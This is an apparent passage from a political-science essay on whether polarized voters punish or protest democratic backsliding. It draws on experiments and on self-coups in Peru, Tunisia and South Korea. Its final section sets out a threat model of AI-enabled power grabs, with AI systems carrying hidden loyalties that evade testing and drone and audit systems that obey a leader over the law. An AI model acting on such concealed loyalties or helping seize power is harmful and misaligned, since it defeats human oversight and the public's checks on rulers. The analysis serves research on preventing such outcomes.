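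The party received about 7.6 million votes, only 5 percent fewer than the 8.1 million it won four years earlier, so desertion was not the main reason it lost. Turnout rose from 62 to 74 percent, and most of the additional votes went to other parties. These totals show only the net change, so some supporters may have left and been replaced by new ones. Still, a candidate-choice experiment would have missed much of what happened, because it forces everyone to vote and so can't measure whether a violation brings a leader's opponents to the polls.

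The result also complicates Svolik and colleagues' warning about lenient nonvoters, which might suggest that higher turnout would help Law and Justice. The former nonvoters who turned out in 2023 may have been unusual, or they may have voted because of abortion or prices and cared little about the courts.

Viktor Orbán lost power in Hungary in April 2026 after 16 years in office. He had rewritten the electoral rules and his allies controlled much of the media, so his defeat shows that voters can remove a leader long after he has tilted elections in his favor. But Hungarians had re-elected him three times after 2010 while he was tilting the elections. By 2026 they had also lived through very high inflation, a stagnant economy and a scandal over a presidential pardon in a child abuse case.

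The opposition had also changed. The winner, Péter Magyar, had belonged to Orbán's own camp until 2024 and led a center-right party, so a conservative who disliked Orbán's conduct no longer had to vote for the left to get rid of him. In terms of Graham and Svolik's model, the platforms had moved closer together, so voters gave up less on policy by switching sides. This explanation fits the experiments well, but one election isn't enough to separate it from the effects of inflation and scandal.

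In the American midterms of November 2026, Democrats flipped seven Republican-held Senate seats to reach at least 54 of 100, and won about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). Mesa attributes the recovery to Trump's erratic leadership and a group of strong Democratic candidates. It did not reflect lasting affection for the party, which only 27 percent of registered voters viewed favorably in a poll some months after its 2024 defeat.

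The president's party usually loses House seats in midterm elections, as Democrats did in 2010 and Republicans did in 2018, so a midterm loss doesn't by itself show whether voters were punishing undemocratic conduct. To isolate the effect of violations, researchers would need to compare candidates who differed in their conduct but faced the same national mood, as Malzahn and Hall did for 2022.

The 2026 Senate race in Texas shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of undemocratic conduct on a single candidate's vote. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, had asked the Supreme Court to invalidate the 2020 results in four states that Biden had won. In May 2026 he defeated the incumbent senator, John Cornyn, in the Republican primary. In November he lost to the Democrat James Talarico in a state that Trump had carried two years earlier. But Paxton had also been impeached over corruption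 allegations in 2023, though the state senate acquitted him, and he was running in a very bad year for Republicans. Each of these handicaps probably made his defeat more likely, and the result alone can't show how many votes he lost because of his attempt to overturn an election.

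## From the ballot to the street: who mobilizes against a power grab

Protesting is public and harder than voting, so fewer people will probably do it. But a protest doesn't need anyone from the leader's own side, an advantage that the voting experiments can't measure.

Suppose 52 of every 100 voters support a leader. His opponents must win over at least 3 of those 52 to beat him in an election, but they can hold a huge protest without any of them. If one in ten of the other 48 marches, 4.8 percent of the electorate is on the streets, or 2.4 million people in a country with 50 million voters.

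The findings on how people judge violations should also apply to protests. Nora, the hypothetical Democrat who believes that shutting out critical newspapers protects democracy, has no more reason to march against the ban than to vote against it. The findings on how people vote apply less well. Ruth objects to the ban and votes for the politician behind it only because the alternative is a Republican. She can join a protest to end the ban without having to support a Republican, so she loses her main reason for staying loyal. That reason returns if the protesters want to remove the leader and a Republican would replace him.

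Calculations of how many voters must defect to defeat a leader don't apply to protests, since no particular crowd size removes anyone from office. Polarization may also weaken voting as a check while strengthening protest, because it makes a leader's supporters less willing to desert him but gives his opponents more reason to march.

A crowd made up only of opponents has limited leverage, however, because the leader never had their votes and may not need them for much else. He does need soldiers, officials and legislators, at least until AI can do their work, and many of them are likely to come from his own side. Similarly, in Weingast's coordination problem, a ruler can often survive one group's anger by keeping the other content.

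As in Fearon's model, people are less willing to protest when they expect few others to turn out. If the police can arrest 1,000 people in a day, someone in a crowd of 2,000 has a 50 percent chance of arrest, and someone in a crowd of a million has a 0.1 percent chance. Survey respondents don't face this risk, and their answers don't depend on what anyone else does.

### Experiments that go beyond a choice between parties

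Most of the experiments stop at the vote, and the few that go further tend to measure something short of protest.

*Citizens as a democratic safeguard* (Jacob 2024) followed the real-life sequence in which voters elect a politician, he acts undemocratically, and they can respond at the next election. Polish respondents first chose between a candidate of Law and Justice, the governing party at the time, and one of the liberal Civic Coalition. After they learned whether their candidate had won, some winning candidates refused to appoint members of another party to the electoral commission, and some losing candidates refused to concede.

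Respondents disapproved of this conduct in their own candidate, but hardly any withdrew their vote at the next election. Better-informed and more liberal voters were more critical but no more likely to withdraw their vote. Jacob measured only approval and votes, so we don't know whether these critics would have signed a petition or joined a march. They at least had a motive, which can't be seen in vote counts.

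The experiment in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding* (Yeung 2025) left out the opposing candidate. In January 2024, 4,234 Americans read about a governor who took six actions, three months apart. The governor shared each respondent's views on taxes, schools, immigration and marijuana, and belonged to the same party if the respondent was a Democrat or Republican. After each action, respondents said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election, which some states allow before a term ends.

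Three quarters of the respondents read about six actions that were all violations. The mildest barred election officials from accepting money from nonpartisan charities, and the worst was a proposal to abolish the state's bipartisan election commission. One group saw the mildest first, another saw the worst first, and a third saw them in mixed order. A fourth group read about a governor who did controversial but democratic things, such as vetoing a bill.

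When the governor began with the worst violation, 52 percent voted for removal immediately, compared with 30 percent when the governor began with the mildest. After two violations, the figures were 68 and 46 percent. In Graham and Svolik's experiment, by contrast, only 13 percent of would-be supporters deserted an undemocratic candidate of their own party. Americans seem much readier to act against their own side when they don't have to choose the other side.

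Some of that readiness has nothing to do with democracy. About 81 percent of respondents voted at least once to remove the undemocratic governor, but 60 percent did so for the governor who had merely been controversial, so the violations account for about 21 percentage points. Both totals are high partly because respondents had six chances to vote for removal. If a loyal person has a 10 percent chance of voting yes by accident or on a whim each time, 47 percent of such people will do so at least once in six tries.

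A recall vote is still a private vote. Yeung suggests that it may also reflect the public pressure behind protests, but leaves protests, petitions and donations for later experiments to measure. In a real recall, voters also think about who would take over.

Strong dislike of the other party did little to protect the governor. An increase of one standard deviation in affective polarization made respondents only 2 to 5 percentage points more likely to never vote for removal.

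Kaftan and Gessler (2024) measured reactions other than voting. They asked Germans and Poles to imagine that a government they had voted for was planning an undemocratic step, such as a ban on demonstrations. In Poland, the people least satisfied with how their democracy worked were the most willing to punish the government, but in Germany satisfaction made no difference. Perhaps dissatisfied Poles were thinking of what their own government had already done to the courts and the media, while dissatisfied Germans had many different complaints.

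Stated intentions are weak evidence about protest, since people can tell a researcher they would risk arrest without risking it. *Mobilizing against Democratic Backsliding* (Blackington et al.) avoids this problem by surveying people who actually protested in Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania. But such a survey leaves out people who considered going and stayed home, and researchers would need to question those people to learn why a leader's own voters so rarely march against him.

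### Three self-coups

A self-coup, in which a lawful leader illegally seizes extra power, usually happens on a single day, so it gives the public the clear signal that gradual backsliding avoids. Three presidents who attempted one met very different reactions:

| | Peru, April 1992 | Tunisia, July 2021 | South Korea, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Alberto Fujimori | Kais Saied | Yoon Suk Yeol |
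| What he did | Closed Congress and suspended the constitution | Suspended parliament and dismissed the prime minister | Declared martial law and sent troops to parliament |
| Public opinion | About 80 percent approved in polls in Lima | 87 percent approved in a poll a few days later | About 75 percent wanted him impeached a week later |
| First crowds | Little resistance | Celebrations the same night | Protests at parliament the same night |
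| Result | Governed until 2000 | Reelected in 2024 with most rivals excluded | Martial law lasted six hours; lost office in April 2025 |

Polarization doesn't explain why Fujimori and Saied succeeded. Fujimori had won the 1990 runoff with about 62 percent of the vote. Even if all of those voters approved of the self-coup, an approval rate of 80 percent means that roughly half of the others did too. Saied had won about 73 percent in 2019, and the same rough calculation gives about half of his former opponents. Neither man had a strong party, so no large partisan camp could explain the approval.

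Both presidents attacked legislatures that most people had come to despise. Peru had been through hyperinflation and was fighting the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency. Tunisia had a stagnant economy and, that summer, one of the world's worst COVID-19 outbreaks. The polls may overstate support for the takeovers, because people are careful about what they tell a stranger just after a president has seized power, but crowds did celebrate in Tunis.

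Opposition in Tunisia grew later. Ennahda, the Islamist party with the most seats in parliament, managed only a brief sit-in outside the building on the first morning. Thousands of people protested against Saied that autumn, and in July 2022 only about 30 percent of voters took part in his constitutional referendum. By then he had ruled by decree for months. As democracy erodes, people have more reasons to protest but less freedom to do so, and a public that waits to see how things turn out may find protest much harder.

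South Koreans resisted martial law the night Yoon declared it. He announced it on television at about 10:30 p.m. Crowds gathered outside the National Assembly while legislators climbed fences to get in, and at about 1 a.m. the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Yoon gave way at about 4:30 a.m. The Constitutional Court later said the Assembly was able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police acted half-heartedly.

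Yoon's opponents could have won that vote alone. It required 151 of the 300 members, and 172 of the 190 who voted came from outside his People Power Party. The other 18 were among his own party's 108 legislators, and their votes made it harder for Yoon to present the result as a partisan maneuver.

Impeachment, by contrast, required 200 votes, and the opposition held only 192 seats. The first attempt, on December 7, failed when nearly all of Yoon's party walked out. After a week of large protests, a second attempt passed with 204 votes, so at least 12 members of his own party must have supported it.

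Most of his party's voters never came to support impeachment. In a Gallup Korea poll that week, about two thirds of People Power Party supporters opposed it. National support for removing Yoon fell from 75 percent in mid-December to 64 percent in early January, as conservatives rallied to him. Some of his supporters also mobilized, and in January 2025 a group of them stormed a Seoul court that had extended his detention.

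South Korea's polarized public mobilized quickly against a self-coup, although most of the president's partisans stood by him. But South Korea had advantages that other countries might lack. Yoon was already unpopular, his opponents controlled the legislature, and many Koreans remembered military rule. He also began with an extreme step, and Yeung's respondents likewise reacted much faster when the governor began with the worst violation.

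A constitutional limit can provide a similar signal without a self-coup. Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, finds that disputes over presidents' attempts to evade term limits were pivotal in ousting would-be autocrats in Bolivia, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador and Zambia. But Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Daniel Ortega in Nicaragua set their term limits aside and stayed in office. In Kaufman's account, term limits generally failed without a strong opposition and widespread mobilization.

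### When the leader's own party objects

Han Dong-hoon, who led Yoon's party, called the martial law declaration wrong soon after it was broadcast. Within two weeks he had lost the party leadership, and the party's remaining leaders opposed impeachment. Conservative voters rallied to Yoon over the same weeks, but it is unclear whether they were following the party's leaders or influencing them.

An experiment can separate the two. In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, Clayton, Davis and colleagues, in *Elite rhetoric can undermine democratic norms*, showed about 2,150 Americans real tweets by Donald Trump. Everyone saw 40 tweets over two surveys. Half of the tweets shown to one group attacked the integrity of the election, while a comparison group saw only ordinary tweets.

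The attacks reduced trust in elections by 0.24 standard deviations among people who approved of Trump and raised it by 0.11 among people who disapproved of him. Average trust did not change because about 32 percent of the sample approved of him, so the two effects nearly cancel (0.32 × 0.24 and 0.68 × 0.11 are both about 0.08).

The attacks didn't measurably change support for political violence or for democracy in general. They may still make a later power grab easier, because a person who thinks the other side rigs elections can see overturning one as defending democracy. The experiment probably understates the effect, since the comparison group had also been hearing Trump's claims for months outside the survey, and 20 more tweets added little to that.

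A leader who endorses a violation of democratic norms can also increase his opponents' resistance to it. *Partisan Cues and Public Support for Democratic Norm Violations* reports another American experiment, in which people supported violations significantly less once they learned that the other party endorsed them, whatever the policy at stake. This effect matters more for protest than for elections, because opponents are the people most likely to protest. It would change few votes, since most of them would vote against the leader anyway.

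Politicians seem to have a harder time talking their own supporters out of tolerating violations. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, several prominent Republicans spoke up for democracy. Researchers later showed 325 Americans a speech by either Arnold Schwarzenegger, the former governor of California, or Mitch McConnell, then the party's leader in the Senate, and showed another 361 an unrelated video. On average, participants had a mildly favorable opinion of Trump.

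The speeches had no detectable effect. Among participants who had watched a speech, 61 percent were willing to see a lost election conceded, compared with 57 percent in the comparison group, a difference well within the margin of error. Views on political violence and the importance of democracy barely moved. The experiment could rule out large effects, but not a real rise of several points in the willingness to concede. Participants also already rated the importance of democracy very highly, so that rating had little room to rise.

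Objections from a leader's own party may still matter. Both speakers had already fallen out with Trump, so his admirers had reason to discount what they said. Watching a single video months after the event is also very different from seeing an entire party leadership object on the night itself. Nobody can test that in an experiment, but South Korea is the closest real example.

Politicians can also stop a leader without changing voters' minds. At least 12 People Power Party members voted to impeach Yoon, although most of their party's supporters disagreed. Kaufman's comparison suggests that legislatures are often decisive. The governing party held a legislative majority at some point in 20 of the 22 countries he examined where democracy eroded, compared with only 3 of the 13 cases where leaders with similar ambitions failed to erode it. Popular leaders win more seats and may also meet less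 resistance for other reasons, so the majority itself may not explain the whole difference. Still, when a leader has a majority, the legislature can stop him only if members of his own side oppose him.

### One-sided crowds in the United States

The American protests of 2025 and 2026 drew millions of people, but hardly any from the president's side. Estimates for the first "No Kings" rallies against Trump, on June 14, 2025, range from 4 to 6 million people, and for the second, on October 18, from 5 to 7 million. The organizers claimed about 8 million for a third round on March 28, 2026.

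The sociologist Dana Fisher, who surveys people at demonstrations, found that the crowds were overwhelmingly on the political left and had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. Harris received about 75 million votes, so if 7 million of her voters marched in October, roughly one in eleven took part. That is close to the proportion in the invented example of a leader with 52 percent support. These protests could therefore be large without Trump's voters.

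The rallies are less informative about how Americans would respond to a self-coup. People marched over immigration raids, spending cuts, the deployment of troops in cities and threats to democracy, and many would have opposed a president with these policies even if he followed the rules. The rallies were also legal and took place on Saturdays, so most participants risked very little. People in Minnesota made larger sacrifices on January 23, 2026, when hundreds of businesses closed and thousands of people marched through Minneapolis in extreme cold against a federal immigration operation. But they were responding to armed agents in their own neighborhoods, so we can't infer how many people elsewhere would strike over a canceled election.

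The absence of Trump's voters also made the protests easier to dismiss. Republican leaders called the October event a "hate America" rally before it took place. Sato notes in *Mobilizing Support or Deepening Divides* that peaceful protests for democracy can win public support and pressure politicians, but protest movements can also deepen political divisions. The outcome depends largely on people who neither march nor strongly support the leader, and who may blame whichever side seems to be causing the trouble.

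### When bystanders punish the defenders

Topaz (2026), in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, builds a mathematical model around such people. Everyone in it, politician or citizen, behaves in one of three ways. Disruptors break democratic norms, defenders confront them, and non-punishers leave disruptors unpunished but penalize defenders for the confrontation.

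People in the model tend to copy whatever works. If a share *x* of the population behaves in a certain way, that share changes at the rate

*x* × (payoff of this behavior − average payoff in the population)

A payoff can be anything that helps a behavior spread, such as votes, approval or access to office. These invented payoffs satisfy Topaz's assumptions:

| Payoff to | When meeting a defender | When meeting a non-punisher | When meeting a disruptor |
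|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Non-punishers | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Disruptors | −2 | 1 | 0 |

If there were only defenders and disruptors, the defenders would always win. But once defenders have nearly taken over, a few non-punishers earn about 1 while defenders earn about 0, because non-punishers avoid the effort of constant vigilance, so non-punishing spreads. When almost everyone is a non-punisher, disruptors earn about 1 and spread in turn, because nobody punishes them. When disruptors dominate, defenders do best again, and the cycle starts over.

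Whether the cycle grows or dies down depends on how the product of the three losses in the table (2 × 2 × 2 = 8) compares with the product of the three gains (1 × 1 × 1 = 1). Here the product of the losses is larger, so the swings become more extreme, and each period of disruption eventually lasts about eight times as long as the one before. If the product of the gains were larger, the population would settle into a stable mixture that still includes some disruptors.

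Topaz also considers a case in which non-punishers can do well even among disruptors, for example because they share in the benefits. Defenders may then disappear for good. Suppose defenders gain 1 when they meet disruptors and lose 1 when they meet non-punishers, while disruptors gain 1 from non-punishers. Non-punishers then need a gain of only 1 × 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 among disruptors to drive the defenders out, half of what defenders gain from meeting disruptors.

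The cycle is less robust than these equations suggest, because in them a behavior can become extremely rare and still recover. In a finite population, it can disappear when the last person who behaves that way changes her mind. When Topaz simulated 1,000 people with one set of payoffs, non-punishers were the first to die out in 74 percent of the runs, and defenders took over the whole population in 73 percent. Disruption kept returning only when people occasionally adopted a behavior at random, which could represent new politicians or a new generation. With these random changes, disruptors held a majority between 19 and 45 percent of the time in populations of at least 1,000.

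The model also assumes that the people who don't punish norm-breakers are the same people who punish those who confront them, which nobody has tested directly. Topaz supports the first tendency with Graham and Svolik's 3.5-point estimate and similar results. The support for the second comes from research on other subjects, such as rude television debates and extreme protest tactics. In the United States in the 1960s, violent protest lost votes for the protesters' side, but nonviolent protest did not. A peaceful march might therefore not provoke the reaction the model requires.

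The model also produces these results only if defenders do worse than non-punishers even when there are no disruptors. A penalty incurred only when defenders confront a disruptor would not be enough. This assumption could hold if people get tired of activists who warn about threats that never arrive, but Topaz does not measure whether it does.

Voters' reluctance to punish their own side at the ballot is poor evidence for either assumption. In a candidate-choice experiment, Ruth counts as someone who doesn't punish undemocratic conduct, because she votes for the Democrat who shut out the newspapers, but she may still be glad that other people are protesting outside his office.

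## Would a polarized public mobilize against an AI-enabled power grab?

Martial law in South Korea lasted six hours, partly because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. In an *AI-enabled power grab*, someone seizes power illegitimately, or makes existing power permanent, by having AI systems do work that once needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and police.

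Rulers have always needed people to fight, run government offices and do the work that pays for the state, and those people can refuse. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, warns of three developments that could free a ruler from needing them. Developers could build AI systems that obey one person instead of the law. Someone could give AI systems a hidden loyalty that testers fail to find. Or a small group could keep for itself AI that is far better than everyone else's at tasks such as hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

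A general or the head of an AI company could also attempt an AI-enabled power grab. But polarization would probably do little to protect them because, unlike a president or a governing party, they would not start with half the electorate on their side.

### Two invented cases

A hypothetical governing party won 52 percent of the vote. In its first year it lets the tax office use AI to choose whom to audit, and in its second it merges the tax, police and immigration databases. In its third it replaces retiring officials with AI agents that follow a minister's written instructions. Each law has a respectable purpose, such as catching fraud. Then the minister adjusts the instructions, and opposition donors, journalists and judges start to face more audits than other people. Hundreds of officials would once have had to go along with this, and some would have resigned or called a newspaper, but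 now only a handful of people know. Elections continue, but the opposition is short of money and tied up in court.

In the other case, a president has lost an election and has ten weeks left in office. His staff have spent two years installing AI systems in the army's drones, communications and command software. The systems passed every test, but they obey the president when his orders conflict with the law. One night he announces that the election was fraudulent. Officers who object find that their accounts no longer work, and drones surround the parliament.

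### What it would take to stop them

For the public to stop either leader with the help of his own supporters, five things have to happen:

| What has to happen | If the party takes legal steps | If the president seizes power overnight | Have voter experiments tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters notice | Uncertain, because the steps are technical and take years | Almost certain, but only after the preparations are complete | No, because they show every respondent the violation |
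| They judge it a violation | Doubtful, because every step is legal | Likely, unless they believe his excuse | Yes |
| Enough of them desert him or protest | They can still vote against him | They can only protest or refuse to cooperate | Partly, because they measure votes but hardly ever protest |
| They act in time | They have years, but no obvious day to start | They have hours or days | No |
| Their action still has force | Yes, while he respects elections or still needs people | Only if he still needs people | No |

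Nobody appears to have asked people directly about an AI-enabled power grab in a published experiment, so the evidence has to come from related questions.

The public would not mobilize if even one of the five conditions failed. If each had an 80 percent chance of being met, independently of the others, all five would be met only 33 percent of the time. The true chance would be somewhat higher, because meeting one condition makes others more likely. People who notice early, for example, have more time to act. Still, evidence that voters care a fair amount about democracy is not enough to settle whether they would mobilize.

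Even a united public would fail to stop a power grab if the government hid what it was doing or no longer needed anyone's cooperation. The claim that polarization would protect the leader rests mainly on his supporters excusing what he does, or condemning it but staying with him anyway.

### Would supporters notice?

In late February 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the AI company Anthropic a deadline to grant the military broader access to its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Ford (2026) reports in *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* that officials threatened to use a Cold War-era law to force the company to comply.

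This dispute concerned tools that someone seizing power would want, although nobody was seizing power in it, and most people had barely heard of it. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), which polled 1,976 American adults on February 25, found that 56 percent had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about it, and 12 percent had heard a lot. Anthropic publicly refused the next day, so awareness probably rose afterward. But a government that automates its tax audits is unlikely to have a public dispute with its supplier that would draw attention to the change.

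Supporters who don't notice the danger themselves can hear about it from journalists, the opposition or a company's engineers. But they have to believe what they hear, and the leader can claim that the evidence is fake.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans between February 2021 and November 2022 to test whether such claims work. Each respondent either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, the politician then stayed silent or falsely called the story misinformation, arguing either that nobody could tell anymore what was true or that the politician's opponents were behind the story.

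Among people who had read about the scandal, both arguments raised support for the politician. In the two experiments that included videos, the increase was 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations compared with silence. In the first of these, 44 percent of people who read about the scandal and got no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who got a false claim of fakery. A false claim also left the politician with more support than an apology did.

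The false claims were much weaker against video. In 2021, neither blaming opponents nor arguing that nobody can know the truth worked. In November 2022, just after the midterm elections, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but the other argument failed again. Schiff and colleagues could not tell whether the elections, growing familiarity with fake videos or differences between the samples explained the change. Convincing fake videos have become much easier to make since then, so false claims may no longer be much weaker against video.

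Video would not help much against the governing party in any case. If an AI system audits the wrong people or has a hidden loyalty, the proof is a set of instructions, a computer log or a statistical analysis. People would read about it, and politicians in the experiments could most easily dismiss evidence of this kind. The president who surrounds parliament with drones would find the evidence harder to dismiss, because thousands of people can see the drones for themselves.

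These results don't prove that polarization makes people disbelieve evidence. The false claims helped politicians across party lines, and they did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal. Some people may have preferred a politician who fights back. The politicians were also out of office, so respondents had little at stake. In another experiment, a fact check could eliminate the politician's gain from false claims.

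### Would they call it a violation?

People often know a democratic rule and excuse their own side for breaking it. American opinion on the government's use of AI already looks somewhat like this. The figures below come from Morning Consult's poll, which it conducted under a Republican administration:

| Percentage who agree | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision to use lethal force | 81 | 81 |
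| Using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Constitution's Fourth Amendment | 74 | 71 |
| AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance | 58 | 43 |
| Penalizing Anthropic is government overreach (only people aware of the dispute) | 57 | 39 |
| They oppose using emergency laws to make AI companies comply | 57 | 29 |

The parties agree on the principles but are far apart on the action the administration was threatening. Fifty-four percent of Republicans supported using emergency laws against the companies.

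This was a poll, not an experiment, so party loyalty isn't the only possible explanation. Republicans may trust the military more under any president, and a person can consistently oppose warrantless surveillance while believing that a supplier shouldn't dictate terms to the Pentagon. A better test would ask the same questions under a Democratic president. Changes in opinion about leaders who break the rules suggest that the answers would shift. Good Authority's *More Republicans now support “strong leaders” who “bend the rules”* (2026) reports that few people in either party wanted such a leader in 2021 and 2023, under Joe Biden, but that more Republicans do under Donald Trump.

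A clear law might make excuses harder. ITIF, the think tank that commissioned the poll, wants Congress to decide openly what AI the military may use. In *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), its vice president, Daniel Castro, argues for clear legal boundaries instead of standoffs between the Pentagon and individual companies. A ban on warrantless AI surveillance could also serve as the kind of focal point Weingast and Fearon describe, because everyone would know which line the government had crossed. Although a governing party with a majority could repeal the ban, doing so would itself be a warning.

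Leaders can also point to a foreign enemy. In December 2023, Frederiksen and Laustsen (2025), in *Interstate Conflict Increases the Appeal of Undemocratic Candidates*, asked 2,611 Americans about Thomas Johnson, an invented presidential candidate from their own party. Half read that Johnson used executive orders to get around Congress and wanted to restrict critical media. The rest read that he was willing to work with Congress and respected critical media. After some unrelated questions, respondents read about an escalating conflict with Russia over Ukraine, one with China over Taiwan, or peace. They then rated how well Johnson would handle the situation and how likely they were to vote for him.

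In peacetime, Republicans, independents and Democrats all strongly preferred the democratic Johnson, and by about the same amount. Under threat of conflict, people still preferred him on average, but by much less. The preference disappeared among Republicans and changed least among Democrats. Independents thought the two versions of Johnson equally able to handle a conflict but would still rather vote for the democratic one.

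Frederiksen and Laustsen think that undemocratic conduct makes a politician look tough, which people value when they feel threatened. In two further experiments, respondents rated undemocratic candidates 20 percentage points higher than others for being aggressive, threatening and intimidating, but 11 to 12 points lower for both warmth and competence.

Johnson had no opponent, so nobody had to choose between him and the other party. In a real election, keeping the other party out would give his supporters another reason to stay with him. For an AI-enabled power grab, the experiment is most worrying because the excuse is already familiar. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Trump opposes slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. A leader could defend automated surveillance, or direct control over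 an AI company, on the same grounds.

But most Americans don't accept every demand that is justified by pointing to China. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred developing AI carefully over moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. The poll question didn't describe a crisis, though, while respondents in the experiment had just read about one.

Many people may welcome the first steps for other reasons. In 16 OECD countries, a narrow majority of 17,000 respondents supported most of the reasons governments give for using algorithms. In the United States, party affects how attractive people find AI as a replacement for officials. In summer 2024, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel asked about 2,500 Americans whether AI should set the Federal Reserve's base interest rate (*Ad Machina*, 2025). Trump first appointed the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, and Biden reappointed him,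 so the researchers could truthfully attribute his appointment to a president of either party.

People were more willing to hand the decision to AI when they read that the other party's president had appointed Powell. DiGiuseppe and colleagues estimate that support for AI rose by more than 45 percent among those who came to see Powell as belonging to the other party because of what they read. They had expected an increase because AI can seem less partisan than an official from the other party.

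A leader who convinces his supporters that the civil service is full of opponents could therefore make automating it popular with them. They may think automation removes bias, even if the leader controls the new systems. The experiment did not test whether people would accept an AI that openly serves their own party, and it dealt with interest rates, a drier subject than police or elections.

An open seizure of power is harder to excuse in these ways. Neundorf and colleagues found that people care more about free elections than about limits on the executive, so a president who cancels an election result would probably shock more of his supporters than a party would if it kept holding elections while automating everything else.

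### Would they turn against their own side?

The closest test of whether Americans punish a party for misusing AI concerns campaign tricks. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, first asked 1,199 people in April 2024 about 15 ways in which campaigns use AI. About 68 percent thought that fake videos attacking an opponent broke the norms of campaigning, compared with 48 percent for using AI to allocate a campaign's resources. (That so many objected even to routine planning suggests a general dislike of AI in politics.)

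In June 2024 the researchers gave 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents either no information or a text about deceptive uses of AI by candidates of one party. Democrats and Republicans who read about their own party recognized that its candidates had violated a norm, but they liked the party as much as people who had read nothing did. Their tests rule out a substantial change in any of the three groups.

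People may not have held a whole party responsible for a few candidates' tricks, or may not have considered the tricks serious enough to change their opinion. This is a likelier explanation than partisans protecting their own side, because independents, who had no side to protect, did not rate either party lower. Supporters of the opposing party did not lower their rating of the deceptive candidates' party either, although many of them probably disliked it so much already that they had little room to go lower. The experiment also measured how much people liked the party, not whether they would vote for the candidate who had deceived them.

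More serious misconduct can change people's opinion of their party, as it did in Aarslew's experiments on election cheating. An AI-enabled power grab is more like a stolen election than a fake campaign video, so Jungherr and colleagues' result probably understates how strongly supporters would react to one carried out openly.

Some people blamed the technology. In a separate experiment with 1,985 Americans, 38 percent of those who had read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns wanted to stop the development and use of powerful AI immediately, compared with 29 percent of those who had read nothing about AI in campaigns. In the experiment about the parties, reading about AI deception by either party made Democrats more supportive of a halt. A party that misuses AI may therefore face demands to restrict AI rather than to leave office.

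The governing party has only 52 percent of the vote, so it would lose its majority if a small share of its supporters switched sides. The president who refuses to leave has already lost an election, so he isn't counting on votes. He needs his supporters to stay at home while others protest, or to come out and defend him.

They might have a selfish reason to abandon him. In the example based on Weingast's model, group A let a ruler exploit group B in return for 9 units a year, 1 more than it received under fair rule. Suppose that after one year AI lets the ruler do without A, and he exploits A too, leaving it with 2. By accepting the bargain, A gains 2 units in the first year (it gets 9 instead of the 7 it would have while resisting) and loses 6 in every later year. If A values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, it should help B whenever

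6*d*/(1 − *d*) > 2

which means whenever *d* is above one quarter. So even fairly shortsighted supporters should refuse to help a leader who will soon be able to do without them.

But they have to suspect that he will turn on them. If A thinks the chance of this is less than one in seven, its expected payoff after the first year is higher with the ruler than under fair rule, so even strong concern for the future gives it no reason to help B. People who like and trust a leader may well think the chance is lower than that.

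Fear of the other party could also keep them loyal. Paula, the hypothetical Democrat, wanted her party to break the rules first only if she put the chance of the Republicans breaking them above one third. Suppose she now believes that the Republicans could use AI to stay in power forever, so that being their victim is worth −16 to her instead of 0. Her threshold then falls to one in eleven. Researchers disagree about how strongly such fears drive people's support for violations, but the fear of losing power permanently would give people more reason to support them than the fear of closed polling stations does.

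Even if none of a leader's supporters turn against him, the other half of the country can still protest. But protests without his supporters already have limited leverage over him, and they would have less if he came to depend on machines instead of people.

### Would they act in time?

AI could give the public less time to react. Suppose a government wants to replace 100,000 officials with loyalists and can find and train 10,000 a year. That would take ten years, and with elections every four years, voters would get at least two chances to stop it. Once the government has an AI agent that can do the job and enough computers to run the copies, it can make 100,000 of them almost at once.

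Real governments would be slower than this, because they would have to buy the computers, connect old databases and fix mistakes. They would also need drones and other machines to replace soldiers, and factories can't build those as fast as software can be copied. The governing party in the invented case would probably still face an election or two before it could ignore the result.

The public may not use that time well. Yeung's respondents were much slower to turn against a governor who began with a mild violation, and tax audits by AI would be among the mildest ways to begin. The party would be easiest to stop while it still depended on thousands of officials, but at that point it would have done almost nothing that people would protest.

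When the president seizes power overnight, people can clearly see it, but they may have no time to respond. If drones had sealed South Korea's parliament in the first ten minutes of martial law, the crowds would have arrived too late to help legislators get inside and vote. Most efforts to prevent such a seizure would have to come during the two years when the president's staff were installing the systems. Voters could do little then, because they would not know about the systems' hidden loyalties, which even the testers had missed.

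### Would their action still have force?

Strikes and protests work by depriving a government of people's cooperation. If people do all of a country's work, a strike by 20 percent of them stops roughly 20 percent of it, but if AI does three quarters of the work, the same strike stops only about 5 percent. Taxes give people similar leverage, because a government that depends on taxing their wages has a reason to keep them working and reasonably content. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, a pilot index of how vulnerable countries are to such backsliding, includes the possibility that AI displaces so many workers that governments depend less on income tax.

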